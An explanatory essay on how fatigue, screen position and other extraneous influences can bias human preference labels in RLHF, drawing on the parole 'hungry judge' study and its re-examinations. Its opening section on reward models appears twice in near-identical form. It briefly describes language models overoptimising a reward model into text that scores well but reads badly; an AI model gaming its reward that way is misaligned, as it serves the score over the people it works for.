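# Extraneous influences on human raters and the audit of preference data

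## How raters' choices become a training signal

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) trains language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, on people's choices between answers. A rater, or annotator, is a person paid or invited to judge what a model writes. The rater reads two answers to the same prompt and picks one, and the record of that choice is a preference label. Developers collect many labels, train a second model to predict them, and use its scores to adjust the language model. The method suits goals that people can recognise but cannot easily write down as a rule, such as tact or clarity.

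Developers want preference labels to reflect the quality of the answers, but the labels may also reflect how tired the rater was or which answer appeared on the left of the screen. These are extraneous influences, meaning things that affect a judgment but have no bearing on the merits of what is being judged. Researchers have looked for such influences in courtrooms for about fifty years, and some of their most famous findings did not hold up on re-examination. What an auditor of preference data can learn from that work depends on what a preference label is and how it is used in training.

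### From the rater's screen to a score

The first step is to collect raters' choices, as the French government does on its public website compar:IA. Termignon, Zilinskas and colleagues (2026) describe the process in *compar:IA*. A visitor types any prompt, and two unnamed models answer side by side. The visitor can continue the conversation, react to single messages, and then vote for the conversation they prefer. The site reveals which models were involved only after the vote. Between October 2024 and February 2026, it gathered more than 250,000 votes from unpaid visitors.

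Lambert (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, describes how commercial labelling contracts work. The buyer and a data vendor agree on detailed written instructions, and the labels then arrive in weekly batches. A typical contract lasts six weeks, and the first weeks are largely for calibration. Raters often give more than a simple choice between two responses. Some early work used an eight-point scale from "A is much better" to "B is much better", with no midpoint for ties. The developers then reduced these ratings to a binary signal for training, so a rater who slightly preferred A and one who thought A was much better produced the same label.

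The next step is the reward model, which is trained on preference labels to give any answer a score. It is usually a language model itself, with a small extra layer that outputs one number instead of text. Nobody tells it what the right number is, since raters supply only choices. The bridge from choices to numbers is the Bradley–Terry model, the assumption that the chance of preferring one answer to another is a logistic function of the difference between their scores:

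P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + exp(r(B) − r(A)))

Here r(A) and r(B) are the scores of the two answers to the same prompt. Equal scores give a probability of one half. A lead of one point for A gives about 73%, and a lead of two points about 88%. Only the difference matters, so adding ten points to both scores doesn't change the probability.

Training uses this formula to fit the reward model's scores to the raters' choices. For each label, the model scores both answers, and the formula converts the scores into a probability that the rater would make the choice they did. The penalty is the negative logarithm of that probability, so it is about 0.1 if the probability was 90% and about 2.3 if it was 10%. Training then adjusts the model's parameters to reduce the total penalty. If 70 of 100 raters choose A over B, the best-fitting lead for A, considering that pair alone, is log(0.7/0.3), or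 about 0.85 points.

The formula has no term for the rater's identity, the time, or each answer's position on the screen. The reward model can therefore account for 70 people choosing A only through differences between the texts of A and B, even if something else influenced their choices.

### From a score to a trained model

In the last stage, the language model (called the "policy" in reinforcement learning) writes answers to a large set of prompts. The reward model scores them, and the training algorithm makes high-scoring answers more likely. No human looks at these answers. The reward model replaces the raters, even on kinds of text that no rater saw.

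That substitution is risky because the scores are only an approximation. A language model trained too hard to raise them drifts into text that scores well but reads badly. Lambert lists repeated phrases, sudden changes of language and tidy mathematical reasoning that ends in a badly wrong answer. The usual safeguard is the KL penalty, named after the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a measure of how far one probability distribution has moved from another. For each answer, the algorithm compares how likely the model in training is to produce it with how likely the starting model was. The more the new probability exceeds the old one, the more the algorithm subtracts from the reward. A stronger penalty keeps the model closer to its starting point. But the penalty does not distinguish changes that raters wanted from those that entered by accident through their labels, and *AI Alignment From Social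 Choice Perspectives* (2026) warns that this stage can magnify small errors in reward.

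## How raters' choices become a training signal

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) trains language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, on people's choices between answers. A rater (or annotator), someone paid or invited to judge what a model writes, reads two answers to the same prompt and picks one. The recorded choice is called a preference label. Developers collect many of these labels, train a second model to predict them, and use its scores to adjust the language model. The method suits goals such as tact or clarity, which people can recognise but cannot easily write down as a rule.

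Developers want preference labels to reflect the quality of the answers, but the labels may also reflect how tired the rater was or which answer appeared on the left of the screen. An extraneous influence is anything that affects a judgment but has no bearing on the merits of what is being judged. Researchers have looked for such influences in courtrooms for about fifty years, and some of their most famous findings did not hold up on re-examination. What an auditor of preference data can learn from that work depends on what a preference label is and how developers use it.

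### From the rater's screen to a score

Anyone can take part in the first step on compar:IA, a public website of the French government (Termignon, Zilinskas and colleagues, *compar:IA*, 2026). A visitor types any prompt, and two unnamed models answer side by side. The visitor can continue the conversation, react to single messages, and vote for the conversation they prefer. The site reveals which models wrote the answers only after the vote. Between October 2024 and February 2026, it gathered more than 250,000 votes from unpaid visitors.

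Lambert (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, describes commercial labelling contracts in which a buyer and a data vendor agree on detailed written instructions and the labels then arrive in weekly batches. A typical contract might last six weeks, with the first weeks spent on calibration. Raters often give more than a simple choice between two responses. Some early work used an eight-point scale from a strong preference for response A to a strong preference for response B, with no midpoint for ties. The developers then reduced these ratings to a binary signal for training, so a slight preference for A counted the same as a strong one.

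The labels go to the reward model, which learns from them to give any answer a score. It is usually a language model itself, with a small extra layer that outputs one number instead of text. No label contains the right number, since raters supply only choices. The bridge from choices to numbers is the Bradley–Terry model, the assumption that the chance of preferring one answer to another is a logistic function of the difference between their scores:

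P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + exp(r(B) − r(A)))

Here r(A) and r(B) are the scores of two answers to the same prompt. If the scores are equal, the probability that a rater picks A is 50%. It rises to about 73% if A scores one point higher than B, and to about 88% if A scores two points higher. The probability depends only on the difference between the scores, so adding ten points to both doesn't change it.

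Training uses this formula to fit the reward model's scores to the raters' choices. For each label, the model scores both answers, and the formula turns the scores into a probability for the choice that the rater made. The penalty is the negative logarithm of that probability, so it is about 0.1 if the model gave the rater's choice a 90% chance and about 2.3 if the model gave it a 10% chance. Training then changes the model's parameters to reduce the average penalty. If 70 of 100 raters choose A over B, the best-fitting lead for A, based on that pair alone, is log(0.7/0.3), or about 0.85 points.

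The formula has no term for who the rater was, what time it was, or where each answer appeared on the screen. The reward model can therefore fit those 70 people's choice of A using only the texts, whatever caused them to choose it.

### From a score to a trained model

In the last stage, the language model (called the "policy" in reinforcement learning) writes answers to a large set of prompts. The reward model scores them, and the training algorithm makes high-scoring answers more likely. The reward model's scores replace the raters' judgments, including on kinds of text that no rater saw.

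That substitution is risky because the scores are only an approximation. A language model trained too hard to raise them starts to produce text that scores well but reads badly. Lambert's examples are repeated text, sudden changes of language, and mathematical reasoning that can be followed but ends in a badly wrong answer. The usual safeguard is the KL penalty, named after the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how far one probability distribution is from another. The more the model in training favours answers that the starting model would hardly ever have given, the more the algorithm subtracts from the reward. A stronger penalty keeps the model closer to its starting point. The penalty applies equally to changes that raters wanted and to unintended changes introduced through their labels. *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives* (2026) warns that this stage of training can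 magnify errors that looked minor in the reward model.

Direct preference optimisation (DPO), which researchers introduced in May 2023, skips the separate reward model. The KL penalty makes this possible. For any given reward, the best model under the penalty has a known form: take the starting model's probability for each answer and multiply it by a factor that grows with the reward. Turned around, the same relation gives the reward from the probabilities:

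implied score of A = β × log(p(A) / p₀(A)) + a term shared by all answers to the prompt

Here p(A) is the probability of the answer under the model in training, p₀(A) is its probability under the starting model, and β is the strength of the penalty. The shared term drops out because the Bradley–Terry formula uses only differences between scores. Developers can therefore put the implied scores into that formula and train the language model on the labels in one step. Lambert reports that DPO tends to perform slightly worse than full reinforcement learning, but that developers use it widely because it is simpler. The change matters less to an auditor than it may seem to, because the assumption about raters is the same and anyone who has both models can compute the implied scores.

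Developers usually go through either route more than once. According to *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026), they keep updating the preference data, the reward models and the safety policies in production. Labels from March and June may therefore concern answers from different models, judged under different instructions.

### Four things that one label can contain

Suppose a tenant writes that the landlord is keeping a deposit of two months' rent, at 850 a month, and asks what to do. Answer A takes five sentences to tell the tenant to demand the 1,700 in writing, set a deadline, and then go to small-claims court. Answer B is three times as long, opens with sympathy, recommends a friendly talk before any letter, and gives the deposit as 1,600.

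A rater who does the sum and picks A has made a judgment of quality. A second rater does the sum but picks B, because a tenant who has to keep living under that landlord may lose more from a fight than from a slow repayment. This is a legitimate difference in values. A third means to click A but hits B, a random error that could as easily have gone the other way. A fourth, at the end of a long shift, skims both responses and picks B because it looks thorough or is on the left. That choice reflects an extraneous influence. The last three raters all leave the same record of preferring B over A.

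The distinction matters because the remedies differ. Misclicks matter less as labels accumulate. Collecting more labels does not settle a difference in values, which requires a decision about whose values should count. A third problem is a habit of choosing the left-hand answer or the long one. Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk (2026), in *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data*, argue that a consistent shift in one direction can survive averaging even when raters work independently. The result is a rater artefact, which is a regularity in preference labels that comes from an extraneous influence or from how the labels were collected.

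Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, point out that raters sometimes choose without having a preference, for example when they have to judge a routine greeting. They accept that a rater who chooses A in 75% of contexts may have a weak preference for it, and that training on such a preference can be defensible. But the same 75% would appear if the rater always chose the left-hand answer and A was on the left three times in four. Bradley–Terry gives A the same lead in both cases. Ghafouri and colleagues also warn against reading every disagreement as a clash of values. One rater may take "helpful" to mean informative and another may take it to mean emotionally supportive, in which case the question needs fixing.

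The hardest distinction to draw is between a rater's taste and an extraneous influence. Termignon and colleagues note that longer, more confident or emoji-filled answers may win votes at similar information quality, and that this is difficult to separate from genuine preference. A person may find the long answer more useful. Whether a liking for long answers counts as an error depends partly on the instructions. *Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture* (2025) told its 3,603 raters, in five countries, to follow their own opinion and not an outside rubric, so that liking is valid data there, though it would be an error under a rubric that asks for brevity. An answer's position on the screen is an easier case, since no sensible instruction would make it count.

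### What the log keeps

According to Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk, an outside analyst typically has the prompt, the two answers and the choice. Timestamps are often available too, but rater IDs are less dependable. The analyst usually has no record of the content the rater saw earlier, the time spent on the task, breaks, workload or any support offered. Their list of what an analyst usually has also omits display order. Display order is easily lost because reward-model training needs only a "chosen" and a "rejected" answer. A dataset that stores pairs in that form doesn't show which answer appeared on the left unless it includes a separate field for position.

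Public datasets differ in whether they let researchers track individual raters. MultiPref includes rater IDs but HelpSteer2 does not, so *Reliability-Aware LLM Alignment from Inconsistent Human Feedback* (2026) had to use each annotation's index as a stand-in for a rater ID, without claiming to identify the actual raters. compar:IA deliberately requires no accounts and keeps only short-term session IDs, to protect privacy. As a result, nobody can follow one visitor over weeks or check whether a particular group of users drives a result.

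The usual data fields don't record some plausible influences on raters, such as response speed. Termignon and colleagues suspect that faster models look more fluent or reliable to voters, while Lambert suggests that a very fast reply can make a model seem less intelligent. Neither reports a measurement, and researchers could not decide between the two views using a log without response times.

*Who Annotates in NLP?* (Kunilovskaya, Bhatia and colleagues, 2026) audited 2,667 annotation tasks from 1,603 language-technology papers published from 2018 to 2025. The papers frequently reported how they recruited annotators and how much the annotators labelled. They often left out training, pay, language proficiency, the handling of disagreements, and agreement figures, especially in studies that evaluate models. The audit covers the whole field, not RLHF in particular, and the companies that buy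 or collect preference labels may hold much fuller logs, but those would help only people inside the companies. Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk concede that outsiders cannot test their most direct prediction, that preferences shift as a rater's exposure to distressing content builds up.

### Where human labels remain in use

Human choices are now one source of reward among several. In mathematics and coding, developers can often check an answer automatically, for example against a known solution, and *A Cheap Verifier is Good Enough* (2026) describes these as the main fields where rewards come from such checks. *JudgmentBench* (2026) names pairwise preferences and rubrics as the two dominant forms of supervision where no such check exists. A rubric breaks quality into explicit criteria, which an AI judge can score one at a time.

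Even the pairwise preferences often come from a model. Lambert estimates that in 2026 a human preference label costs about a dollar or more, sometimes above ten dollars per prompt, while an AI label costs less than a cent. Most popular open datasets for DPO-style training now contain AI judgments. Human labels are still used, but in narrower roles. Some pipelines send the difficult items to people and the rest to an AI judge, and Nvidia has trained models on a mixture of human and AI labels. Chatbot companies also show their own users two answers and record which one they choose. Lambert writes that companies across the industry still regard human data as a major technical advantage, although no study has established whether it gives finer control over a finished product.

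Lambert's rule of thumb is that human data is noisy but has little bias, while AI data has little noise and more bias. An audit should test the assumption that human data has little bias, because if tired or hurried raters lean the same way, some of what looks like harmless noise in their labels is bias.

### Why compare raters with judges

Courts keep records of long sequences of decisions by trained people, including who decided, when, and in what order. Most preference datasets lack such records. Researchers have used court records to test whether rulings vary with factors that should not matter, most famously in a study of parole decisions before and after meal breaks. Critics have used the same kind of record to show how the scheduling of cases can produce a pattern that looks like bias. Raters also work through long queues under written standards, so the same suspicions and objections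 apply to their decisions.

A courtroom finding that tired judges refuse more requests does not translate directly into a prediction about raters. A judge usually decides one case at a time and can become harsher in all of them, but a rater who becomes harsher still has to pick one of two answers. In the Bradley–Terry formula, marking both answers down by the same amount leaves the probability of choosing each one unchanged, so general severity cancels out. Fatigue can bias a preference label only through something that differs between the answers, such as their length or their place on the screen.

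The comparison between judges and raters is also weak because the stakes differ. A parole judge decides whether a person goes free and may have to give reasons and face an appeal, whereas a rater may never hear again about a label that cost its buyer a dollar. Lower stakes plausibly make raters more prone to habit and haste, so even solid evidence that judges resist some influence would not show that raters do.

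## The meal-break study of parole judges and what later work found

*Extraneous factors in judicial decisions* (Danziger, Levav and Avnaim-Pesso, 2011) reported that Israeli parole judges granted about 65% of requests at the start of a session and almost none by the end. After a meal break, the rate returned to about 65%. The psychologist Daniel Kahneman, who had edited the paper for its journal, retold the finding in *Thinking, Fast and Slow* the same year. By October 2021 the paper had more than 1,400 citations, according to *Beware the Lure of Narratives* (Chatziathanasiou, 2022). Most people who cite the paper call the finding the hungry judge effect.

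### Eight judges over fifty days

The researchers collected 1,112 rulings that eight judges made on 50 days over ten months. The judges averaged 22.5 years of experience and sat on two parole boards, which together handled about 40% of the country's parole requests. A criminologist and a social worker advised the judges. Nearly four in five requests were for parole, and the rest were for smaller changes, such as the removal of a tracking device or a transfer to another prison.

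A judge heard 14 to 35 cases a day and spent about six minutes on each. A late-morning snack and lunch split the day into three sessions, and the judge chose when to take both breaks. The researchers counted a ruling as favourable if the judge granted the request and as a rejection otherwise. Decisions to postpone the matter made up 48% of the rejections. By this definition, judges rejected 64% of requests.

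Danziger and colleagues suspected that the judges were mentally depleted. According to this theory, making decisions uses up a limited mental resource, which rest, food or a better mood can restore. A depleted judge would choose the easier ruling, which the researchers took to be refusal because it leaves things as they are. Two measurements supported this assumption. Favourable rulings took 7.37 minutes on average, against 5.21 for unfavourable ones, and their written verdicts were about 90 words long, against 47.

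Differences between prisoners could also have produced the pattern. The researchers therefore ran logistic regressions, which estimate how the odds of a favourable ruling change with one factor while the others stay fixed. They gave each judge a separate baseline so that differences in leniency between judges could not produce the pattern. They also controlled for the seriousness of the crime, the months served, earlier imprisonments, the prisoner's sex and ethnicity, and whether a rehabilitation programme was available. In the first version of the analysis, six of the nine opening positions (three in each session) still had clearly better odds of a favourable ruling. All eight judges granted more requests at the start of a session than at the end.

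Judges might also have had a quota for grants and refused everyone after filling it. To test this, the researchers added to their model the share of requests that the judge had granted so far that day. Under a quota, a high share would predict refusals, but a high share predicted further grants. When they put the position of a case and the minutes since the break into one model, only position predicted the rulings. They took this as a hint that making decisions tired the judges more than the passage of time did, although the two measures rose together so closely that the data could hardly separate their effects.

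These controls cannot account for differences between early and late cases that the files did not record. The study therefore depends on the order of cases being arbitrary, and Danziger and colleagues argued that it was. The judge learned the details of a case only when the prisoner appeared, and so could not time a break to suit the next case. The type of case just decided did not predict a break. With rare exceptions, a prisoner's turn depended on when the prisoner's lawyer arrived, and the lawyers waited in a room where they could not follow the hearings. In surveys afterwards, neither lawyers nor board members knew that position made a difference. Within sessions, the recorded characteristics of prisoners showed no significant trend.

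The researchers acknowledged that they could not tell whether food or rest helped, because every break involved both. They also had not measured the judges' mood or mental resources.

### Prisoners without lawyers

Later in 2011, in the same journal, Keren Weinshall-Margel and John Shapard disputed that the cases were heard in an arbitrary order. They re-examined the data, collected more of their own, and interviewed people involved in the hearings, including a panel judge. They learned that the boards tried to finish all the cases from one prison before a break and start on another prison afterwards. Within a session, prisoners without a lawyer usually went last. These prisoners accounted for about a third of the cases and succeeded 15% of the time, compared with 35% for prisoners with a lawyer. Weinshall-Margel and Shapard also suspected that lawyers with several clients presented their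 strongest cases first.

Under such a routine, the success rate would fall within each session and jump after the break, even if the judges never tired. But the routine alone would not account for the size of the fall in the original study. If every prisoner at the start of a session had a lawyer and none at the end did, the success rate would fall from 35% to 15%, less than a third of the original fall. Lawyers who presented their best cases first could have made the fall larger, but nobody had measured that.

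In their published reply, the original authors denied that the order of cases followed the prison of origin, though Chatziathanasiou notes that they had data on this for only five of the 50 days. They said that too few lawyers had several clients for this to affect the results. They also added legal representation to their regressions and reported that position and the meal break still predicted the ruling, but they did not report how much the effect shrank. A result can remain statistically significant after losing half its size, and this one was famous for its size. Glöckner (2016), in *The irrational hungry judge effect revisited*, thought it unlikely that the effect had stayed as large. He added that controlling for a factor measured in rough categories, such as the severity of an offence, may remove only part of the distortion.

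### An effect too large for its supposed cause

Glöckner put the original result on a scale that allows comparison with other psychological findings. If the success rate falls from 65% to 5%, the odds of success fall by a factor of about 35:

(0.65 / 0.35) / (0.05 / 0.95) ≈ 35

A standard conversion turns this into Cohen's d, the difference between two groups measured in standard deviations:

d = ln(35) × √3 / π ≈ 1.96

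Psychologists conventionally call an effect size of 0.8 or more large. A pooled analysis of laboratory experiments on mental depletion gave estimates between −0.10 and 0.25 after correcting for journals' tendency to publish positive results. A joint replication by 23 laboratories, with 2,142 participants, found an effect of 0.04.

The psychologist Daniel Lakens thought the size of the effect was reason enough to dismiss the study. He compared it with the difference in height between 21-year-old men and women in the Netherlands. If hunger affected people that strongly, he wrote, society "would fall into minor chaos every day at 11:45".

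This is a good argument that depletion does not explain the whole drop in favorable rulings, but a weaker one that depletion had no effect, because a morning of parole hearings may tire people more than a laboratory task does, as Glöckner conceded. It also does not show what else caused the drop.

### How an unbiased judge can produce the slope

Glöckner proposed an answer based on the extra two minutes that favourable rulings took. He simulated a judge who never tires and never makes a mistake:

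1. He generated 10,000 cases in random order and made 36% of them favourable, as in the original data. The judge's condition could not change any outcome.
2. He gave each case a length. Favourable cases averaged 7.37 minutes and unfavourable ones 5.21, with random variation around both averages (a standard deviation of two minutes).
3. The judge worked through the queue in sessions of at most 60 minutes. If the next case would run past the limit, the judge took a break and opened the next session with that case.
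4. He then worked out the share of favourable rulings at each position, as the original researchers had done.

The share of favourable rulings fell steeply towards the end of a session and jumped at the start of the next. It fell because the judge chose cases that would still fit before the break. The table shows how this works for the case lengths Glöckner assumed.

| Minutes left | Favourable cases that fit | Unfavourable cases that fit | Favourable share of cases heard |
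|---|---|---|---|
| 15 | almost all | almost all | 36% |
| 8 | 62% | 92% | 28% |
| 5 | 12% | 46% | 13% |
| 3 | 1% | 13% | 6% |

With five minutes left, for example, the favourable share is 0.36 × 0.12 / (0.36 × 0.12 + 0.64 × 0.46), or about 13%. Some sessions end after seven cases and others after eleven, so the fall begins well before the last position on the graph. This is selective dropout, a false trend caused by some kinds of case being less likely to be reached late in a session. It can arise wherever people work through a queue under a time limit, including in annotation sessions.

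The jump after the break has the same origin. The case that opens a session is the one that would have crossed the 60-minute mark in the session before, and long cases are more likely to cross it. The chance that such a case is favourable is roughly the share of the judge's time that favourable cases take up:

0.36 × 7.37 / (0.36 × 7.37 + 0.64 × 5.21) ≈ 44%

In the simulation, sessions opened at about 45%. The real ones opened at 65%.

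All this assumes that the judge has some idea of how long the next case will take. Danziger and colleagues had said that judges knew nothing about upcoming cases. Glöckner replied that a judge would need only a rough impression of the length, not a guess at the ruling, and could get it from the amount of paper in the file, the presence of a lawyer or a clerk's manner.

He also tried a version without foresight, in which the judge stops after whichever case runs past the limit, and the slope disappeared. Whether this judge reaches a tenth case depends on how long the first nine took, which is unrelated to the merits of the tenth.

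The slope reappeared when Glöckner copied one detail of the original analysis and let successive rulings resemble each other slightly. The original graph omitted the last 5% of cases in each session, because few sessions ran that long. If a session's final case is removed, a case stays in the data only if the judge heard another one after it. Late in a session, the cases that remain are mostly short, and short cases are mostly refusals. The final case, which ran over time, is more likely than average to be long and favourable, so the cut removes too many favourable rulings from the late positions. The cut made the slope steeper in the version with foresight and created one in the version without, where the drop was only about 15%.

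Glöckner removed the end of each individual session, but it isn't certain that the 2011 study did the same. The description in the 2011 paper would also fit a cut that took the rarest, highest positions off the graph, which would not have distorted the remaining positions. The paper mentions the cut only in connection with its graphs, not its regressions.

Glöckner estimated that time management could account for a drop of 15% to 45%, depending on how much foresight judges had. He could not explain why success rates were so high at the start of the day, when no case was likely to have been left over from an earlier session, and his account did not easily explain why rulings also became less favourable as the minutes passed. He concluded that the original study had overestimated the effect of order and depletion, but left open whether there was a smaller effect. He had no access to the rulings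 themselves, because the people who had given the original researchers access did not allow them to share the data.

### The original rulings re-examined

Daljord, Urminsky and Ureta (2019), in *A Test of the Status Quo Theory of Depletion*, did obtain the rulings, from Levav, and found the same pattern. Their graph kept every position with at least two rulings, and the success rate still fell from about 60% to near zero, so the 5% cut had not created the fall. The very last points are unreliable, however. If judges granted 30% of requests at a late position with only two rulings, there would be a 49% chance that both were refusals.

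Daljord and colleagues were mainly interested in the explanation. If granting parole takes more mental effort than refusing it, a judge who has granted five of the last eight requests should be more depleted than one who has refused all eight, and so less likely to grant the ninth. They built this into a statistical model in which a judge grants parole when a weighted sum passes a threshold. The sum includes the judge's general leniency, the facts of the case, its position, the minutes elapsed and the number of paroles granted so far in the session. If the theory is right, the weight on the number of paroles granted must be negative.

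The estimates contradicted the theory, because more grants earlier were associated with more grants later, much as the 2011 quota test had shown. When the researchers allowed fatigue to affect each judge differently, the data strongly contradicted the theory for only some judges, but overall they found little support for it. They did not rule out fatigue in a broader sense, which is hard to test because it is consistent with so many patterns.

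Their test assumes that no unrecorded factor makes neighbouring cases alike, which Weinshall-Margel and Shapard's work gives reason to doubt. If a board hears all the prisoners from one prison together, and that prison sends strong candidates, grants will follow grants even while the judge is tiring. The result is therefore evidence against the original explanation, but it is not conclusive.

### New rulings from the same setting

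*Early Release via Parole and Recidivism* (Meier, Levav and colleagues, August 2025) is the closest thing to a replication. Two of its four authors, Levav and Avnaim, had worked on the original study. The new paper examines whether early release makes prisoners less likely to reoffend. Simply comparing released prisoners with the rest cannot answer this, because judges release the prisoners who look most promising. The team therefore used a prisoner's position in the session, which was arbitrary but affected release.

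The dataset contains 804 rulings on new parole requests, drawn from 2,360 cases collected by hand from files of 2005, 2006 and 2008. The success rate fell from about 60% early in a session to around 30% late in it. With all controls included, each further position in the session lowered the chance of parole by 1.4 percentage points, or about 14 points over ten positions. Few prisoners were heard late enough to face the lowest success rates. The typical position was the fourth or fifth, and 58% of all requests succeeded.

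Meier and colleagues suggest that the 5% cut in the original graph may be one reason the fall was so much smaller than before. Postponements look at least as important. The 2011 study counted them as rejections, and they made up about 31% of all its rulings. Without them, its overall success rate would have been about 52% instead of 36%, which is not far from the new figure. Meier and colleagues left out 779 cases that judges had postponed for administrative reasons, and they report that postponements became more common as a session went on. Part of the fall in the 2011 study may therefore have been a rise in postponements. Judges might postpone a decision because they are tired, but they might also do so because a document is missing.

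The team also tested the older objections. Only one of the 12 characteristics they compared across positions showed a significant trend. Later prisoners were less likely to have a lawyer, as Weinshall-Margel and Shapard had said. Prisoners in the first three positions were 17 percentage points more likely to have one, and prisoners with a lawyer were 18 points more likely to get parole. Multiplying the two gives about three points, so representation can explain only a small part of the slope. When the team analysed prisoners with and without lawyers separately, the slope appeared in both groups. Accounting for the prison of origin, which they knew for only some cases, changed little.

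Meier and colleagues found that the length of a case hardly changed with its position in the session, whereas Glöckner's account predicts that long cases will cluster at the start. Glöckner's simulations also imply that the slope should nearly vanish without the first or last few cases. When Meier's team dropped the first three or the last three cases of each session, the slope became smaller but remained substantial. It also persisted when they removed the last five minutes of every session, and when they controlled for the judge's ruling on the previous request.

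These tests are the best evidence that scheduling does not fully explain the effect. But they come from the same court, and from a team that could answer its main question only if the effect existed. The researchers signed a confidentiality agreement, so outsiders cannot rerun the analysis.

The two papers also disagree about how the order of prisoners was set. In the 2011 paper, it depended on when their lawyers arrived. In the 2025 paper, the prison service set a random order, according to officials, though late vans and traffic sometimes disrupted it. Only about 40% of the prisoners in the newer data had a lawyer, so lawyers' arrival times cannot have decided most of the order. Either procedure could be arbitrary, but the uncertainty matters because the findings depend heavily on how the order was set. Position in the queue might be related to something missing from the files, such as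 pending charges. The team calculates that such hidden differences would have to matter more than three times as much as the recorded ones to account for the whole slope.

### An arraignment court with fixed meal times

Judges in the Israeli study chose their own breaks, which made Glöckner's explanation possible. *Pretrial release judgments and decision fatigue* (Shroff and Vamvourellis, 2022) examines a large city court in the United States where lunch and dinner breaks come at set times. Judges there hold arraignments, short hearings soon after an arrest at which they either release the defendant without conditions or impose some restriction, usually bail. The data cover 96,318 arraignments before 41 judges between 2010 and 2015. The hearings roughly follow the order of arrest.

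The raw figures look a little like the Israeli ones. The release rate fell by almost 20 percentage points between 9 and 11 in the morning, and by almost 10 points in the first hour and a half of the evening shift. But the proportion of felonies, the type of defence lawyer and the courtroom also varied with the time of day.

Shroff and Vamvourellis adjusted for these differences and many others, including the charge, the defendant's record and the judge. They combined two models, one of when each kind of case was heard and one of how judges ruled, in a way that gives a sound estimate if either model is right. After the adjustment, the release rate fell by about 6 points between 10am and 1pm, and by about 6 points between 6pm and 9.15pm. It stayed flat in the sessions after lunch and after dinner.

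Meals made no visible difference. The researchers found a rise of 0.5 points from the half hour before lunch to the half hour after it, with a 95% confidence interval from −2 to 3, which rules out a jump close to the size of the one in the Israeli data. The result for dinner was similar but less informative, because some judges seem to have worked through dinner.

Release may not always be the harder choice for an arraignment judge, so the researchers also measured how often judges agreed with prosecutors. Prosecutors usually ask for bail, and a tired judge might find it easier to agree. In the 39,157 cases with a recorded request, judges agreed with prosecutors about as often late in a session as early in it, and lunch had no significant effect.

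The researchers acknowledge that an unrecorded change in the defendants could still hide some fatigue. They think this implausible, because the change would have to cancel the fatigue almost exactly in the afternoon and again late at night. The 6-point falls they did find could likewise be due to fatigue or to differences between the cases that even a rich set of records did not capture.

### Traffic courts with one-minute hearings

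If fatigue affects judges' decisions at all, it should do so where they decide quickly and little is at stake. Hemrajani and Hobert (2024), in *The Effects of Decision Fatigue on Judicial Behavior*, studied traffic cases from 2019 and 2020 in Pulaski County, Arkansas. An arraignment there takes about a minute, and one judge told the researchers he could hear as many as forty in an hour. Confirming the charge is the easy decision, because the charge usually rests on an officer's testimony and the judge has little to weigh against it at this stage.

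The share of charges judges dismissed at arraignment fell from around 30% at the start of a session to under 18% at the end, with offence type, judge, plea and legal representation held constant. The abstract and results both report a fall, although one sentence in the paper's conclusion states the opposite. The time of the hearing had no significant effect on the fines drivers paid or on dismissals at trial.

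Selective dropout of the kind Glöckner described is very unlikely to explain the result. When a case takes a minute, a judge who avoids long cases before lunch affects only the last few minutes of a session. Court staff also told the researchers that the order of cases was random. However, the main model did not include the driver's record, and a clean record can persuade a judge to drop a minor charge.

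Hemrajani and Hobert attribute the difference between arraignments and trials to the stakes and the time available. A driver whose charge survives arraignment can still contest it, while a driver who loses at trial faces punishment. This is plausible, but only 1,793 of the 16,513 charges that came to a hearing went to trial, and a trial takes one or two hours, so a judge has few of them in a session. An effect on trial outcomes could easily go unnoticed with so little data. The researchers also acknowledge that they cannot distinguish fatigue from other causes, such as a judge's sense of having dismissed enough charges already.

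### Existence, size and cause

Favourable rulings probably do decline modestly during some court sessions. The decline has appeared in three court systems, and in each it remained after adjustment for the recorded facts of the cases. However, the American arraignment judges showed no decline after their meals, and the Arkansas data showed none at trial.

The original fall from 65% to near zero is not a credible estimate of how tiredness affects judges, because it included postponements, relied on very few cases at the latest positions, and was not corrected for lawyers or for how judges time their breaks. The later estimates are about 14 percentage points over ten positions in Israel, about 12 over a session in the Arkansas arraignments, and 6 or zero in the large American court. Even these may be too high if early and late cases differed in ways that were not recorded.

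The cause is the least certain part, and hunger is the explanation with the weakest support. Nobody measured hunger in any of these courts, and the one study with fixed meal times found no recovery after eating. Daljord and colleagues tested the theory that granting requests drains judges, and it did badly. General fatigue, haste and remaining differences in case mix are all still possible explanations. Separating them would take an experiment that assigns cases to positions at random and fixes the breaks in advance, which courts can rarely allow.

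Chatziathanasiou worries about how people use the finding. Writers on artificial intelligence in law often cite it to answer the objection that algorithms are biased, as the economist Jennifer Doleac did in 2017 when arguing for machine learning in criminal justice. If meal breaks sway judges' parole decisions, software looks better by comparison. But that comparison depends on sound evidence about the judges, and the software brings its own risks, such as hidden discrimination and judges who trust its advice too readily. Chatziathanasiou also fears for public trust in the courts. Far-right politicians in Germany have used the study to demand harsher sentences and a "diet" for judges, meaning less funding.

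Chatziathanasiou concluded in 2022, from the evidence he discussed, that there is no hungry judge effect. That went further than Glöckner, who had shown only that much of the pattern could arise without one. The newer Israeli rulings now count against Chatziathanasiou's conclusion. The warning applies even if a small effect is real. A company that wants to replace its human raters with an AI judge because people get tired would need to know how much tiredness changes its raters' choices and how large the AI judge's errors are on the same answers.

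## Weather, sport, lost sleep and the previous case

Researchers have reported that judges are influenced by several irrelevant factors besides meal breaks, including the heat outside the courthouse, a defeat for the local football team, an hour of lost sleep, and the judge's own previous ruling. The heat and sleep findings did not hold up when Holger Spamann of Harvard Law School reanalyzed the data. The football findings have held up better, though they rest on far fewer events than their reported sample sizes suggest. The influence of the previous ruling matters most to anyone who audits raters, because it comes from working through a queue rather than from events outside the court.

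### Hot days in immigration courts

In *Temperature and Decisions*, Heyes and Saberian (2019) examined about 207,000 asylum cases in American immigration courts between 2000 and 2004. They matched each case to the weather in the court's city and compared the same judge's rulings on warmer and cooler days, holding constant the season, the applicant's nationality, air pollution and other features of the weather. Although the courts were air-conditioned, each additional 10°F outdoors lowered the chance of asylum by 1.075 percentage points. Applicants in this dataset succeeded about 16% of the time, so the relative fall was 6.55%.

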